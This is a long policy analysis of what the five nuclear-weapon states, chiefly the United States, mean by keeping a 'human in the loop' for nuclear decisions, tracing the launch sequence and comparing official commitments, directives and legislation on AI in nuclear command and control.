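# What the five nuclear-weapon states mean by a "human in the loop" for nuclear decisions

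## How a nuclear launch is decided and where AI could enter

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. As their armed forces adopt more artificial intelligence (AI), all five have said that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Officials and analysts often shorten this to a "human in the loop", which roughly means that a system cannot act until a person authorises it. But a nuclear launch involves many actions, from the first satellite signal to the command that fires the missile, and computers have been involved in some of them since the Cold War. A promise to keep a human in the loop may cover all of these actions or only one.

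They all run through nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3: the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links a state uses to watch for attack and to order the use of its nuclear weapons or hold them back. The American version grew piecemeal over decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists the five functions the Pentagon assigns them as monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the forces and keeping those forces ready. The official definition of directing the forces covers terminating an operation and disabling weapons as well as executing an order.

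Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, compared NC3 in the five states and found a growing literature on the United States but little public information on the other four. The most detailed public account of a launch decision is also American. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, reconstructed the decision minute by minute as an outside expert. The other four states differ in who decides, with what forces and how fast, but the order of the steps in his account is still a fair guide to what any of them has to do.

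### From detection to launch

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) starts with a scenario in which Russia fires long-range missiles at the United States. Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust while the boosters are still burning and send the data to several warning centres simultaneously. Ground radars detect the missiles later, in mid-flight. American procedure calls for both kinds of sensor because a fault or natural event that causes a false alarm in an infrared detector is unlikely to cause one in a radar.

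Next, teams at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, and at Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the US nuclear forces, assess the warning. They must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles are heading for North America. Medium or high confidence is enough to bring in the president. Staff then set up an emergency conference by telephone or video with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other senior people. Blair notes that some fail to join in time, both in exercises and in real events. Those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

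The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat, the possible responses and their consequences, chiefly civilian deaths in Russia, and recommends a response. An aide who stays close to the president carries a satchel, the "football", which reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can ask for an option outside the book if there is enough time. The president alone then decides, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the decision.

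Lin (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that in every known arrangement, the leader's decision passes down a chain of people who must get a valid order to the launchers and stop anything else from reaching them. In the United States, the president reads out a code from a card, the "biscuit", to prove their identity. The Pentagon's war room then turns the president's choice into a launch order about half the length of a tweet. The order contains the chosen option, the time to fire, the codes that unlock the weapons and further codes that prove the order is genuine. The crews of submarines, bombers and land-based missiles receive it directly and compare the codes with their own. The land-based crews then set the targets, unlock the missiles and send the launch signal.

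A president who orders a launch could not cancel it if the warning turned out to be false, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit. Bombers are the exception in practice. On Blair's schedule, those based in the United States need eight to twelve hours before they fire or drop their weapons, and a second order can still reach the crew in that time.

Blair gives these times for an attack by long-range missiles:

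| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report their first level of confidence |
| 4 to 9 | Staff notify the president and connect the advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | The STRATCOM commander presents the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles; warning teams confirm the attack |
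| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president states a choice and authenticates it |
| 18 to 20 | The war room writes and sends the order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews check the order and send the launch signals |
| 22 to 27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to land |
| 35 to 40 | US submarines begin to fire |
| 50 to 60 | US warheads land in Russia |

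### How many minutes the leader has

Blair's estimate gives the president seven of the thirty minutes to decide, and even that is generous, because the briefing on options comes before radar has confirmed the satellite reports. A president who waited for that confirmation might have to wait until minute 15, leaving two minutes to choose. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts allow the president less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative puts the time for weighing options at two to three minutes at best. Nobody outside government can determine which estimate is right, and the timing would vary in a real crisis, but no published estimate gives the president as much as half of the missile's flight time.

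A submarine can fire from much closer. Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* gives a flight time of 15 minutes from a submarine on forward patrol, half that of a missile launched from Russia. Blair published no separate schedule for this case, but his intervals allow a rough estimate. Notifying and briefing the president takes until minute 10, and the steps between the president's choice and the launch signal take another five minutes. That leaves the president no time to deliberate, so a state that meant to respond before impact would have to shorten the conference, skip steps or decide part of its response beforehand. Blair expects that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the US coast would probably go undetected until they arrived.

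The problem is worse for Europeans because they are closer to Russia. The Independent estimates that a ballistic missile would reach London in about six minutes from Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and in perhaps ten minutes or a little more from Russia proper. A British prime minister could not complete the American sequence in that time.

Not every nuclear decision would have to be made within half an hour. Lin thinks a nuclear war is much more likely to grow out of a conventional war than to begin with a surprise attack, and leaders might then weigh nuclear use for hours or days. A state can also strike first, without waiting for an attack. The half-hour schedule matters because it is the hardest case and because it shaped the American system.

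### Launch on warning

The decision is rushed because US missile silos cannot move and Russia knows where they are. To survive a large attack, the missiles in them have to be launched before the attacking warheads land. Strategists use the term "launch on warning" for firing after sensors report an attack but before anything has exploded. American officials also speak of "launch under attack", and the Nuclear Threat Initiative applies that name to much the same option. The danger is that sensors can report an attack that isn't happening, as they have before, and a state that launched on such a warning would start a nuclear war.

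A declassified 1968 history from Strategic Air Command, which then ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, suggests that a "fire on warning doctrine" was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at US missile silos (National Security Archive, 2019). By the Carter and Reagan years, the option had entered the US war plan and official policy on nuclear use.

Submarines depend less on fast warning because strategists generally expect a missile submarine at sea to survive a first strike. In Blair's timeline, the American boats begin firing only after Russian warheads have started to land. The importance of fast warning therefore varies with a state's forces. A state that could retaliate from the sea days later need not act on a mistaken alarm at minute four. However, its leaders and command posts may not survive to give the order.

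American analysts disagree about whether to keep the option of launching this quickly. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service argue that without it a president would have to wait for better information, which would have been the right response to every false warning of the Cold War. Defenders reply that the president is already free to wait. They add that a president would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous signals for an all-out attack, and that having both prompt and delayed responses strengthens deterrence. The critics have the stronger argument about the freedom to wait, because it is worth less to a president who has just heard that the silos will be gone in twenty minutes.

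### Always and never

Any nuclear command system must meet two demands. The weapons must always work when the leader orders their use, even after an attack has wrecked much of the network, and they must never work otherwise, whether by accident or through unauthorized use. US officials call this the "always/never" requirement, and Cortino and Murphy describe its two halves as opposed. For example, a lock that keeps out a rogue officer may also keep out a legitimate crew whose codes have not arrived, and a backup transmitter that guarantees delivery of a real order could also send a false one. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly passed on a practice launch order as a real one.

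Earlier American reforms mainly addressed the "never" side. Dumbacher, of the Council on Foreign Relations, includes even the rule that only the president can order a launch, because it was meant to keep the decision away from military commanders. The rule does not prevent a properly authorised order based on bad information, a kind of failure that software in the earlier steps could help cause or prevent.

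### Three kinds of software

"AI in nuclear command" can refer to programs with very little in common.

In fixed-rule automation, the oldest type, a programmer writes the rules and the same input always gives the same output, so an engineer can trace how the program reached a result. Saltini notes that these programs handle predictable tasks well but do worse in complex or uncertain situations. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union used automation for the logistics of launch orders and for missile targeting and guidance. Both also automated part of their early warning to give officials more time to deliberate. According to Mishra and Reiner's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), early-warning systems still use fixed rules to recognise a launch and calculate the missile's path before a human operator checks the result.

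In machine learning, engineers feed a program large amounts of data instead of writing the rules themselves. The program adjusts a great many internal numbers until it captures the patterns in the data, then applies those patterns to new cases. Lin stresses that people generally cannot read these numbers as rules, so they cannot usefully explain why the system reached a given conclusion, and that the system finds correlations, which need not be causes. A further difficulty for nuclear warning is that real examples of nuclear escalation are scarce, so developers would have to train the system on simulated data.

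Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and similar products, are machine-learning systems trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. This training lets them summarise reports, draft documents and answer questions in fluent prose. They can also produce false statements in the same confident tone as true ones.

The use of systems that follow fixed rules in early warning and targeting is well documented, but the use of newer kinds of AI is not. Lin wrote in June 2025 that the public does not know how any particular state uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command. The uses analysts discuss are therefore possibilities, and the steps in a launch decision show where each would occur.

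During detection and assessment, machine learning could combine readings from many sensors and distinguish real launches from other sources of heat faster than people can. If this worked, the leader might have a few more minutes to decide. Lin acknowledges that it could help resolve conflicting signals faster, but also that it could make a false report of attack more likely under some conditions. A language model could condense intelligence reports and diplomatic messages for the people on the emergency conference. In a Heritage Foundation commentary, *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use such models to understand how a conflict might escalate, but warns against reducing human involvement in launch decisions.

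At the options step, machine learning could compare routes and targets, and a language model could write up the choices. Lin considers it safer for AI to help choose targets in advance, when planners have time to check the result, than in real time. A program that is a modest planning aid in peacetime could be a serious hazard if used at minute nine.

After the decision there is less to interpret and more to verify, so fixed rules suit tasks such as comparing codes. Machine learning might find a route for the order through a damaged communications network. It might also help on the "never" side by recognising authorised staff, for instance from the way they walk, before they get near a weapon.

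Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer make the launch decision, and he regards talk of giving ChatGPT the launch codes as a caricature. The open questions are about the steps before and after the decision, where software could affect what the leader is told in those few minutes and what happens to the order afterwards.

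## What a promise of human control can cover

A promise of human control may or may not cover those steps, depending on how a government words it. Most of the terms come from an older debate about conventional weapons that can find their own targets, and some of them don't fit a head of state deciding on nuclear war.

### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out. With a human in the loop, the system must wait for a person's approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene. For example, a gun that protects a ship from missiles might wait for a sailor to press "fire", open fire unless the sailor presses "stop", or open fire with no stop button.

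A naval gun that fires only with a sailor's approval may still find and track a missile without help, so the sailor is in the loop for firing but not for tracking. Similarly, a state could truthfully claim to have a human in the loop for launching nuclear missiles while software alone determined which satellite readings indicated an attack.

Definitions of a "human in the loop" differ even for the act of firing. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* gives a strict one that requires "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". The association attributes this definition to the US Department of Defense in 2012, but the department's directive on autonomous weapons from that year contains neither the definition nor the phrase "in the loop".

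The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026 but not published, contains another definition. Bloomberg News saw the document and reported, in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that it describes human-in-the-loop systems as ones in which "a human initiates actions". The document also describes future systems in which AI would initiate actions and people would monitor them. An officer who approves a machine's proposal is in the loop by the usual definition but arguably not by this one.

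### Directive 3000.09

Much of the debate about autonomous weapons starts from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09. It sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon, the category closest to "in the loop", attacks only the individual targets or specific target groups that a human operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. If an operator can intervene and end the attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, the autonomous weapon is "human-supervised", commonly called "on the loop".

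A weapon counts as semi-autonomous as long as a human keeps control over the selection of targets. Its software may still find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and steer the munition.

The directive's general rule for all these weapons is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) links this wording to the view that "in the loop" is misleading, because it suggests that somebody guides the weapon continuously from launch to impact, which is rarely possible. But the directive does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguity when it reissued the text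 in January 2023.

The directive also does not ban any weapons. An autonomous weapon needs the approval of three senior officials before development and again before it enters service, with a few exceptions, such as weapons for defending a base or ship against a sudden attack. The deputy defence secretary can waive that review in an emergency. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

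Some of the smaller changes in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) matter for the comparison with nuclear weapons. The new text replaces "human control" over target selection with "operator control", although an operator is still a person. It explains that a specific target group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft but not a type of aircraft. It also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and drops a 2012 rule that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not choose new targets if it loses contact with its operators.

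CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the Pentagon to update the 2023 directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask how he would limit the risks of a revision that reduced human judgement over the use of force (Gallego 2026). The nuclear commitments that borrowed from the directive's vocabulary were made before this revision.

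### From a weapon's operator to a head of state

Neither version of the directive mentions nuclear weapons, but its language spread to nuclear policy. In 2022 the US government promised a human "in the loop" for nuclear employment, and in 2023 members of Congress introduced a bill to bar the use of public money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system. Su and colleagues note that the nuclear promise is stricter than the standard the Pentagon applies to conventional weapons. But a definition built around selecting targets still leaves out most of what matters in a leader's decision.

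A tank crew normally selects a target and decides to attack it in the same act. In a nuclear war plan, these decisions are separate: planners choose most of the targets in advance, and the leader decides whether to fire, when, and which plan to use. The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if a person has selected the targets, even if the weapon controls when it fires. Applied literally to nuclear weapons, that definition would include a machine that could launch on its own against targets a person had approved. Nobody wrote the definition with such a machine in mind, but the example shows that a promise about target selection would do little to guarantee human control over the decision to start or join a nuclear war.

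The definition also leaves the informing stage to software. This is easier to accept when an operator has another way to check a target, such as a camera or a report from troops nearby. A president in the half-hour scenario has only the information provided by the warning system and the staff. Early-warning and planning software would probably fall outside the 2023 directive because it is not a weapon system.

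Stopping a mistake is also harder. Supervision from "on the loop" assumes that the operator can intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable, which for a ballistic missile means before launch. The tolerance for error is different too. The Department of Defense explains in the 2023 text that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", not avoiding all risk by never attacking. An army can work out an acceptable failure rate for a gun that shoots down rockets, but it is hard to see what rate would be acceptable for a nuclear launch.

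### Six terms that sound alike

Official statements also use broader terms than "in the loop". China has spoken of humans taking "ultimate responsibility", Britain of "human political control", and Russia of human involvement and judgement. Russia has also objected to several related phrases because international law does not define them. None of these terms has an agreed meaning. The working definitions below are paired with imaginary systems that meet one term but fail the next.

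Human responsibility means that a person answers for what the system does. A fully automatic launcher could meet this requirement if the law made the defence minister answerable for it, but it would not meet a requirement for human involvement, which means that a person takes part somewhere in the process.

Suppose a technician loads a launcher's target data every morning but can neither start nor prevent a launch. That is human involvement, but not human control over the launch. If a colonel has to turn a key before anything fires, and can refuse, there is human control, but still not political control, which requires that power to lie with the country's political leadership.

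A president could hold that power and give the staff a standing instruction to fire whenever the computer recommends it. The president keeps political control, because the instruction can be withdrawn, but nobody exercises human judgement about the particular case. A president who reads and thinks about each recommendation does exercise judgement. But a president with two minutes to think and no source except the computer would still lack meaningful human control, which requires enough information, enough time and real power to decide otherwise.

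Meaningful human control does not guarantee accountability, so a state that promises one has not necessarily promised the other. A ruler with good advisers, several days to think and full power over the weapons would have meaningful control, but might still answer to no court, parliament or electorate.

### Four questions for any commitment

1. Which stages does it cover? Informing means producing the warning, the assessment and the options. Deciding is the choice itself, and executing is carrying it out. Some commitments add terminating, which means ending nuclear use, for example by recalling bombers or holding back missiles that have not yet fired. Qualifying words matter here. Britain, France and the United States have promised human control over actions "critical to" informing and executing decisions, but Su and colleagues found that states have yet to set out fully which actions those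 are.

2. Which human does it name? The satellite analyst, the general who briefs the leader, the leader and the missile crew are all humans in the process. A promise of "a human in the loop" could be true of a crew member who turns a key without knowing why the order came. "Political control" points to the top of the chain, but does not necessarily promise anything about the people who produce the warning.

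3. What must that person be able to do? Saying yes to a machine's proposal takes less than refusing it, asking for an alternative or stopping an action already under way. The debate on conventional weapons offers a fuller list. In a 2024 United Nations report that Su and colleagues summarise, states said that operators need sufficient information about the weapon and its surroundings. Operators should also be able to exercise judgement, limit the targets and the duration, area and scale of use, change the mission, and interrupt or switch off the system.

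4. Is it law, policy or a statement? A law binds the government until the legislature changes it. A policy binds officials until their superiors change it, and a statement mainly puts the speaker's reputation at stake. Directive 3000.09 is policy, which is why a presidential memorandum could order a rewrite within 90 days. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts. A restriction that exists only in policy does not by itself make a use unlawful.

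### Four test cases

The following hypothetical cases each put software at a different point in the launch process. A commitment that covers one may not cover another.

In the warning case, a machine-learning model combines satellite and radar data and reports incoming missiles. The leader has a few minutes to accept or reject the report, and nothing fires without the leader's order. Saltini's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) describes a similar use, in which AI would do more of the vetting of possible launches before anyone informs military and political leaders.

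The leader is clearly in the loop for the decision. Whether anyone is in the loop for the warning depends on whether staff can examine the model's report and hold it back, which is difficult if they cannot tell how the model reached its conclusion. More time would help only if the leader could use it to consult a source other than the model, such as a radar whose readings reach the staff separately. In 2022, Britain, France and the United States promised to give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". Su, Chernavskikh and Wan point out in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that this promise is separate from the promise of human control and does not explicitly mention AI.

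In the options case, a model ranks the possible strike plans and the leader, who may have hours to choose, sees the top few. Saltini reports that AI seems particularly valuable for evaluating possible responses, among other uses. The leader can reject every plan on the list, so a human makes the final choice. But the leader cannot consider a plan that the model ranked too low to appear, and may not know that it existed. If the model gave little weight to the chance that an enemy would back down, a plan to wait might never make the list. The staff can correct this if they see the full ranking and the reasons for it, and if the leader can ask for other options.

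In the advance-order case, the leader orders ahead of time that a machine fire the missiles at a fixed list of targets if sensors report that the capital has been destroyed. Nobody has to approve the launch when it happens. The leader has authorised a rule, and no person checks whether the capital has really been destroyed, though a supporter could argue that a human remains in the loop because the leader authorised the launch and approved the targets. If the leader had left the same instruction with a submarine captain, somebody would still have to read it and judge whether its conditions were met. Adding an officer who can stop the machine would put a human on the loop, provided the officer survives and has time to act.

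In the retargeting case, the leader orders a strike and software then reassigns the missiles, perhaps because some were lost in their silos. If the software only redistributes missiles among targets in the plan the leader approved, it does something like what Directive 3000.09 allows a semi-autonomous weapon to do. If it can add targets, it may change the decision itself. For example, a leader might approve a strike on remote bases, and the software might then redirect a warhead to a command post inside a city. A general order to attack "missile forces" would not count as selecting the targets under the 2023 directive, because a class of targets is not a specific target group.

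The table applies the working definitions to each case. For retargeting, it assumes that the software can add targets without asking anyone.

| Term | Warning | Options | Advance order | Retargeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | Yes | Yes | In name, though the leader may be dead | Yes |
| Human involvement | Yes | Yes | Only beforehand | Only before the change |
| Human control | Over the launch, not necessarily the warning | Over the choice, not necessarily the list | Only while someone can cancel the order | Over the strike, not the new targets |
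| Political control | Over the launch | Over the choice | Over the rule, not the moment | Over the strike, not the new targets |
| Human judgement | On the response, perhaps not on the warning | On the plans shown | On the rule, not the event | On the original plan |
| Meaningful human control | Only with time and separate evidence | Only if the leader can get other plans | No | No |

A promise that a human will make the decision therefore does little to restrict the software in the warning, options and retargeting cases. It rules out the advance-order case only if the person has to decide at the time, after learning what has happened. A commitment has to cover informing to restrict the software in the warning and options cases, and executing to restrict it in the retargeting case. A promise of human responsibility restricts very little in any of these cases, because a government can name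 someone as responsible for almost any machine.

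## The United States: a human for informing and executing the president's decision

The United States has promised to keep a human involved in informing and executing the president's decision, as well as in the decision itself. Its official texts could therefore, in principle, restrict the software in all four test cases. How strict these texts are depends on a few words that no government has defined, and the United States has changed some of those words from one text to the next.

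### The joint paper of 2022

For the August 2022 Review Conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), which listed nine measures to reduce nuclear risk. In the seventh, they promised "human control and involvement" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" each state's "sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons.

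The three governments called this consistent with "long-standing policy", so they were not presenting it as a new restriction. Neither the sentence nor the rest of the paper mentions AI, so the promise applies to an old fixed-rule program as much as to a language model. That makes it broader than a ban on AI. It also makes the strictest reading implausible, because fixed-rule programs have done part of the early-warning work for decades.

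"Control" is a stronger requirement than "involvement", since a person can be involved in a launch without controlling it. Because "and" joins the terms, each action should require both, so "involvement" adds nothing to "control". But a government that wanted more freedom could read the phrase as requiring control over some actions and only involvement in others.

The promise depends mostly on the meaning of "critical", which Su and colleagues found that states have yet to define fully. For example, a program calculates a missile's path from satellite data, and a person checks the result. Without the calculation, nobody would know where the missile was heading, so it is critical in the ordinary sense. If checking counts as control, a machine-learning model could replace the program as long as a person still checked the result. If only the formal report to the president is critical, the promise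 doesn't cover the calculation at all.

"Informing and executing" covers what happens before and after the choice, but the sentence doesn't mention a human making the choice itself. The three governments seem to have taken that for granted. "Sovereign decisions" means only that each state decides for itself. It leaves open who within the state decides, which suits three countries with different arrangements.

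In the same list, the three governments said they keep their weapons under "persistent positive control" to prevent accidents and unauthorised detonations. This belongs to the "never" half of the always/never requirement. It does not protect against a genuine order that a president bases on a false warning. That risk falls under the human role in "informing" the president's decision.

### From the posture review to the 2026 report

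In October 2022, the Biden administration published its Nuclear Posture Review, a formal statement of US nuclear policy. As the Arms Control Association quotes it, the administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for the same critical actions as in the joint paper, but tied them to "decisions by the President to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". Unlike the joint paper, the review names the person who decides and adds the decision to stop. Read literally, this addition means that software that detected a false alarm could not call off a strike without a person's approval.

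Two former officials explained the sentence's origin in *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, had recommended that states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Chris McGuire, then at the White House, suggested a similar US commitment. He recalls that Pentagon officials found the idea strange and wondered why anyone would let AI make such a decision. In his account, the sentence made it into the review partly because Pentagon officials had more pressing disagreements to deal with.

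McGuire also rejects the popular summary "no AI in NC3". He wants AI everywhere in the system, especially in early warning, except in the decision to use nuclear weapons. The published sentence goes further, because "informing" the decision includes early warning. It is still compatible with his view if AI may do the work as long as a person remains in the loop. But if the Pentagon paid as little attention as McGuire remembers, it may not have considered how much "informing" would cover. Later texts from both the Biden and Trump administrations have kept the word.

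Of these executive-branch texts, only the October 2024 version was written specifically to limit AI. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) describes a presidential memorandum and an accompanying framework that sorted uses of AI into regulated categories. Agencies were prohibited from using AI to remove a human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. They could seek a yearly waiver from the safeguards on "high-impact" uses, but not from this or any other prohibition.

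The same framework allowed intelligence reports that rest "solely" on AI output, provided the reader received sufficient warning. Suppose such a report claimed that an enemy was fuelling its missiles. If the report was critical to informing the president, the ban should have required a person in the loop before it arrived, but if it was only background, the warning was enough. The missing definition matters in practice because an official would have to decide which rule applied.

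In May 2026, the Trump administration restated the promise in its national report to that year's Review Conference. According to the Arms Control Association, it undertook to retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to initiate or terminate nuclear use. The main change from the 2022 sentence is that the new version omits "all actions critical to" before "informing and executing". Pranay Vaddi, who was senior director for arms control on Biden's National Security Council, quotes the 2022 sentence as also beginning with "in all cases".

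The new wording could make the promise stronger or weaker. Without "critical", the government can no longer exempt an action by calling it minor. But the older wording required a human for each critical action, whereas the new one might require only one human at some point in the informing stage and another in the executing stage. Under that interpretation, an analyst who checked one sensor reading could satisfy the requirement for the informing stage, even if software did the rest. The administration has not published an explanation that settles the matter.

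The table sets out the five texts. It includes section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, the only statute among them.

| Text | What it requires | What it covers | Whose decision | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper, July 2022 | Human control and involvement | All actions critical to informing and executing | The state's, on nuclear use | Joint political statement |
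| Posture review, October 2022 | A human in the loop | All actions critical to informing and executing | The president's, to initiate and terminate use | Policy |
| AI framework, October 2024 | No use of AI to remove the human in the loop | Actions critical to informing and executing | The president's, to initiate or terminate use | Instruction to agencies |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | AI "should not compromise" the principle of positive human actions | Executing | The president's, on nuclear use | Statute |
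| National report, May 2026 | A human in the loop, in all cases | Informing and executing | The president's, to initiate or terminate use | Statement of policy |

The phrase "in all cases" suggests no exception for a war that has already turned nuclear, but McGuire, one of the people behind the sentence, expects the human role to shrink in such a war. He is sure that leaders will delegate decisions once nuclear weapons are being used, and he thinks AI might even make some of the decisions to use more of them, though not the initial one. He was speculating about a war, not describing a plan.

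### What Congress has put into law

Congress wrote its own version in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* (U.S. Congress), part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law. The section opens with a "sense of Congress", a formal expression of opinion, that AI could help secure communications and early-warning networks, make planning more efficient, and model how weapons work so that engineers can maintain the stockpile. Congress then calls for particular care that AI does not make strategic assets easier to compromise.

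In the second half, Congress sets a policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether by affecting how the weapons function, how crews validate messages from their commanders, or "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

"Positive human actions" is stricter than human supervision because someone has to do something, such as send an order or turn a key, and merely not pressing "stop" doesn't count. Vaddi thinks the phrase goes further than the posture review because it suggests that every commander to whom a president delegates part of a nuclear operation must also be in the loop. The plural "actions" makes that a reasonable reading, but the text doesn't list the commanders or the actions.

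In other respects Congress promised less. The policy clause covers executing the president's decision but not informing it, and it leaves out the decision to end nuclear use. It also assumes that the president decides, so it protects the human actions that follow an authorisation but not the authorisation itself. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, nevertheless claims in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the provision keeps final authorisation of nuclear use firmly under human control.

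The provision also isn't much of a legal barrier. Congress wrote "should not" rather than "shall not", and it attached no penalty, spending ban or duty for a named official. A president who wanted to automate part of a launch would face an awkward statement of national policy in law, but opponents would have little to enforce under this section alone.

Congress has not replaced it with anything stronger. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* lists the notable nuclear provisions of the fiscal 2026 act, signed in December 2025. They cover missile numbers, bomber costs and faster weapons development, but none addresses AI or human control.

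The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Arms Control Today. Unlike section 1638, this prohibition would be binding, but it would cover only the decision, which hardly anyone proposes to hand to a computer. The committee did not add a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

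The House committee's bill would instead make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The revised directive might then cover software that draws up options, if the Pentagon applied it to nuclear plans. ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026) reports that the full House passed the bill 216 to 212 in July 2026. In mid-November the two chambers still had to negotiate a common text, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), so neither version was law.

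### The policy without a new posture review

The broader promises about informing the president's decision therefore remain policy, which a president can change without Congress. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he did not plan a formal posture review, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). He praised the first Trump administration's 2018 declaratory policy. Because that policy predates the human-in-the-loop sentence by four years, the 2026 national report is the better guide to the current administration's position.

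The same administration's position on the 2024 ban is less clear, because Trump's June 2026 memorandum ordering the rewrite of Directive 3000.09 may or may not have left the ban in force. Vaddi notes that during the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use, a Pentagon spokesperson said that a human must remain in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons. This reassurance covers only that decision, so it does not settle whether the wider ban still applies.

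The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) explains that the Pentagon is conducting a less formal "nuclear strategy review" instead of a posture review. In August 2026, Colby told a conference in Omaha that he wanted to give the president "credible, rational nuclear options", including limited ones for regional crises (Arms Control Association, 2026). Limited strikes give planners more choices to compare and may involve more commanders. Vaddi expects the hard questions about automation to arise with such strikes, when a commander needs a rapid analysis of a changing battlefield and has to decide how much of that analysis to leave to AI.

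### Who the humans are

The officials in the chain have different powers, and "a human in the loop" could refer to almost any of them.

Only the president can authorise or terminate the use of US nuclear weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* calls this a core tenet of US strategy since the Cold War. The committee's reasons are that it preserves civilian control of the armed forces and lets the country respond to an attack in time. Correll, the nominee to lead Strategic Command, answered only "Yes" when the committee asked whether he agreed with the president's sole authority.

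The advisers can influence the president's decision but cannot veto it. By law, the chain of command runs from the president through the defence secretary to commanders such as the head of Strategic Command. The president may send orders through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who, as Correll points out, commands no forces. According to the website PolicyRisk, no law obliges the president to consult any of these people, and no other official has to authorise a launch. The website is weak evidence by itself, but its account fits Blair's description of advisers who speak only if the president asks them.

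Correll's answers also show that informing a president involves more than sensor data. He said a recommendation to use strategic forces would probably depend on the president's objectives, the state of the forces, the likely effects on American and allied interests, and the consequences of using the weapons or holding them back. The recommendation would also have to comply with the law of armed conflict, he said. Software could calculate some of these effects, but an officer would still have to judge which ones mattered.

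The staff who authenticate an order and the crews who compare its codes do not check whether the attack is real or the response is wise.

At the end of the chain, people act in pairs. The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or the equipment that can launch one. Each member of the pair must know the procedures well enough to notice if the other makes a mistake or does something unauthorised. In a launch centre for land-based missiles, two officers must act together to send the launch signal.

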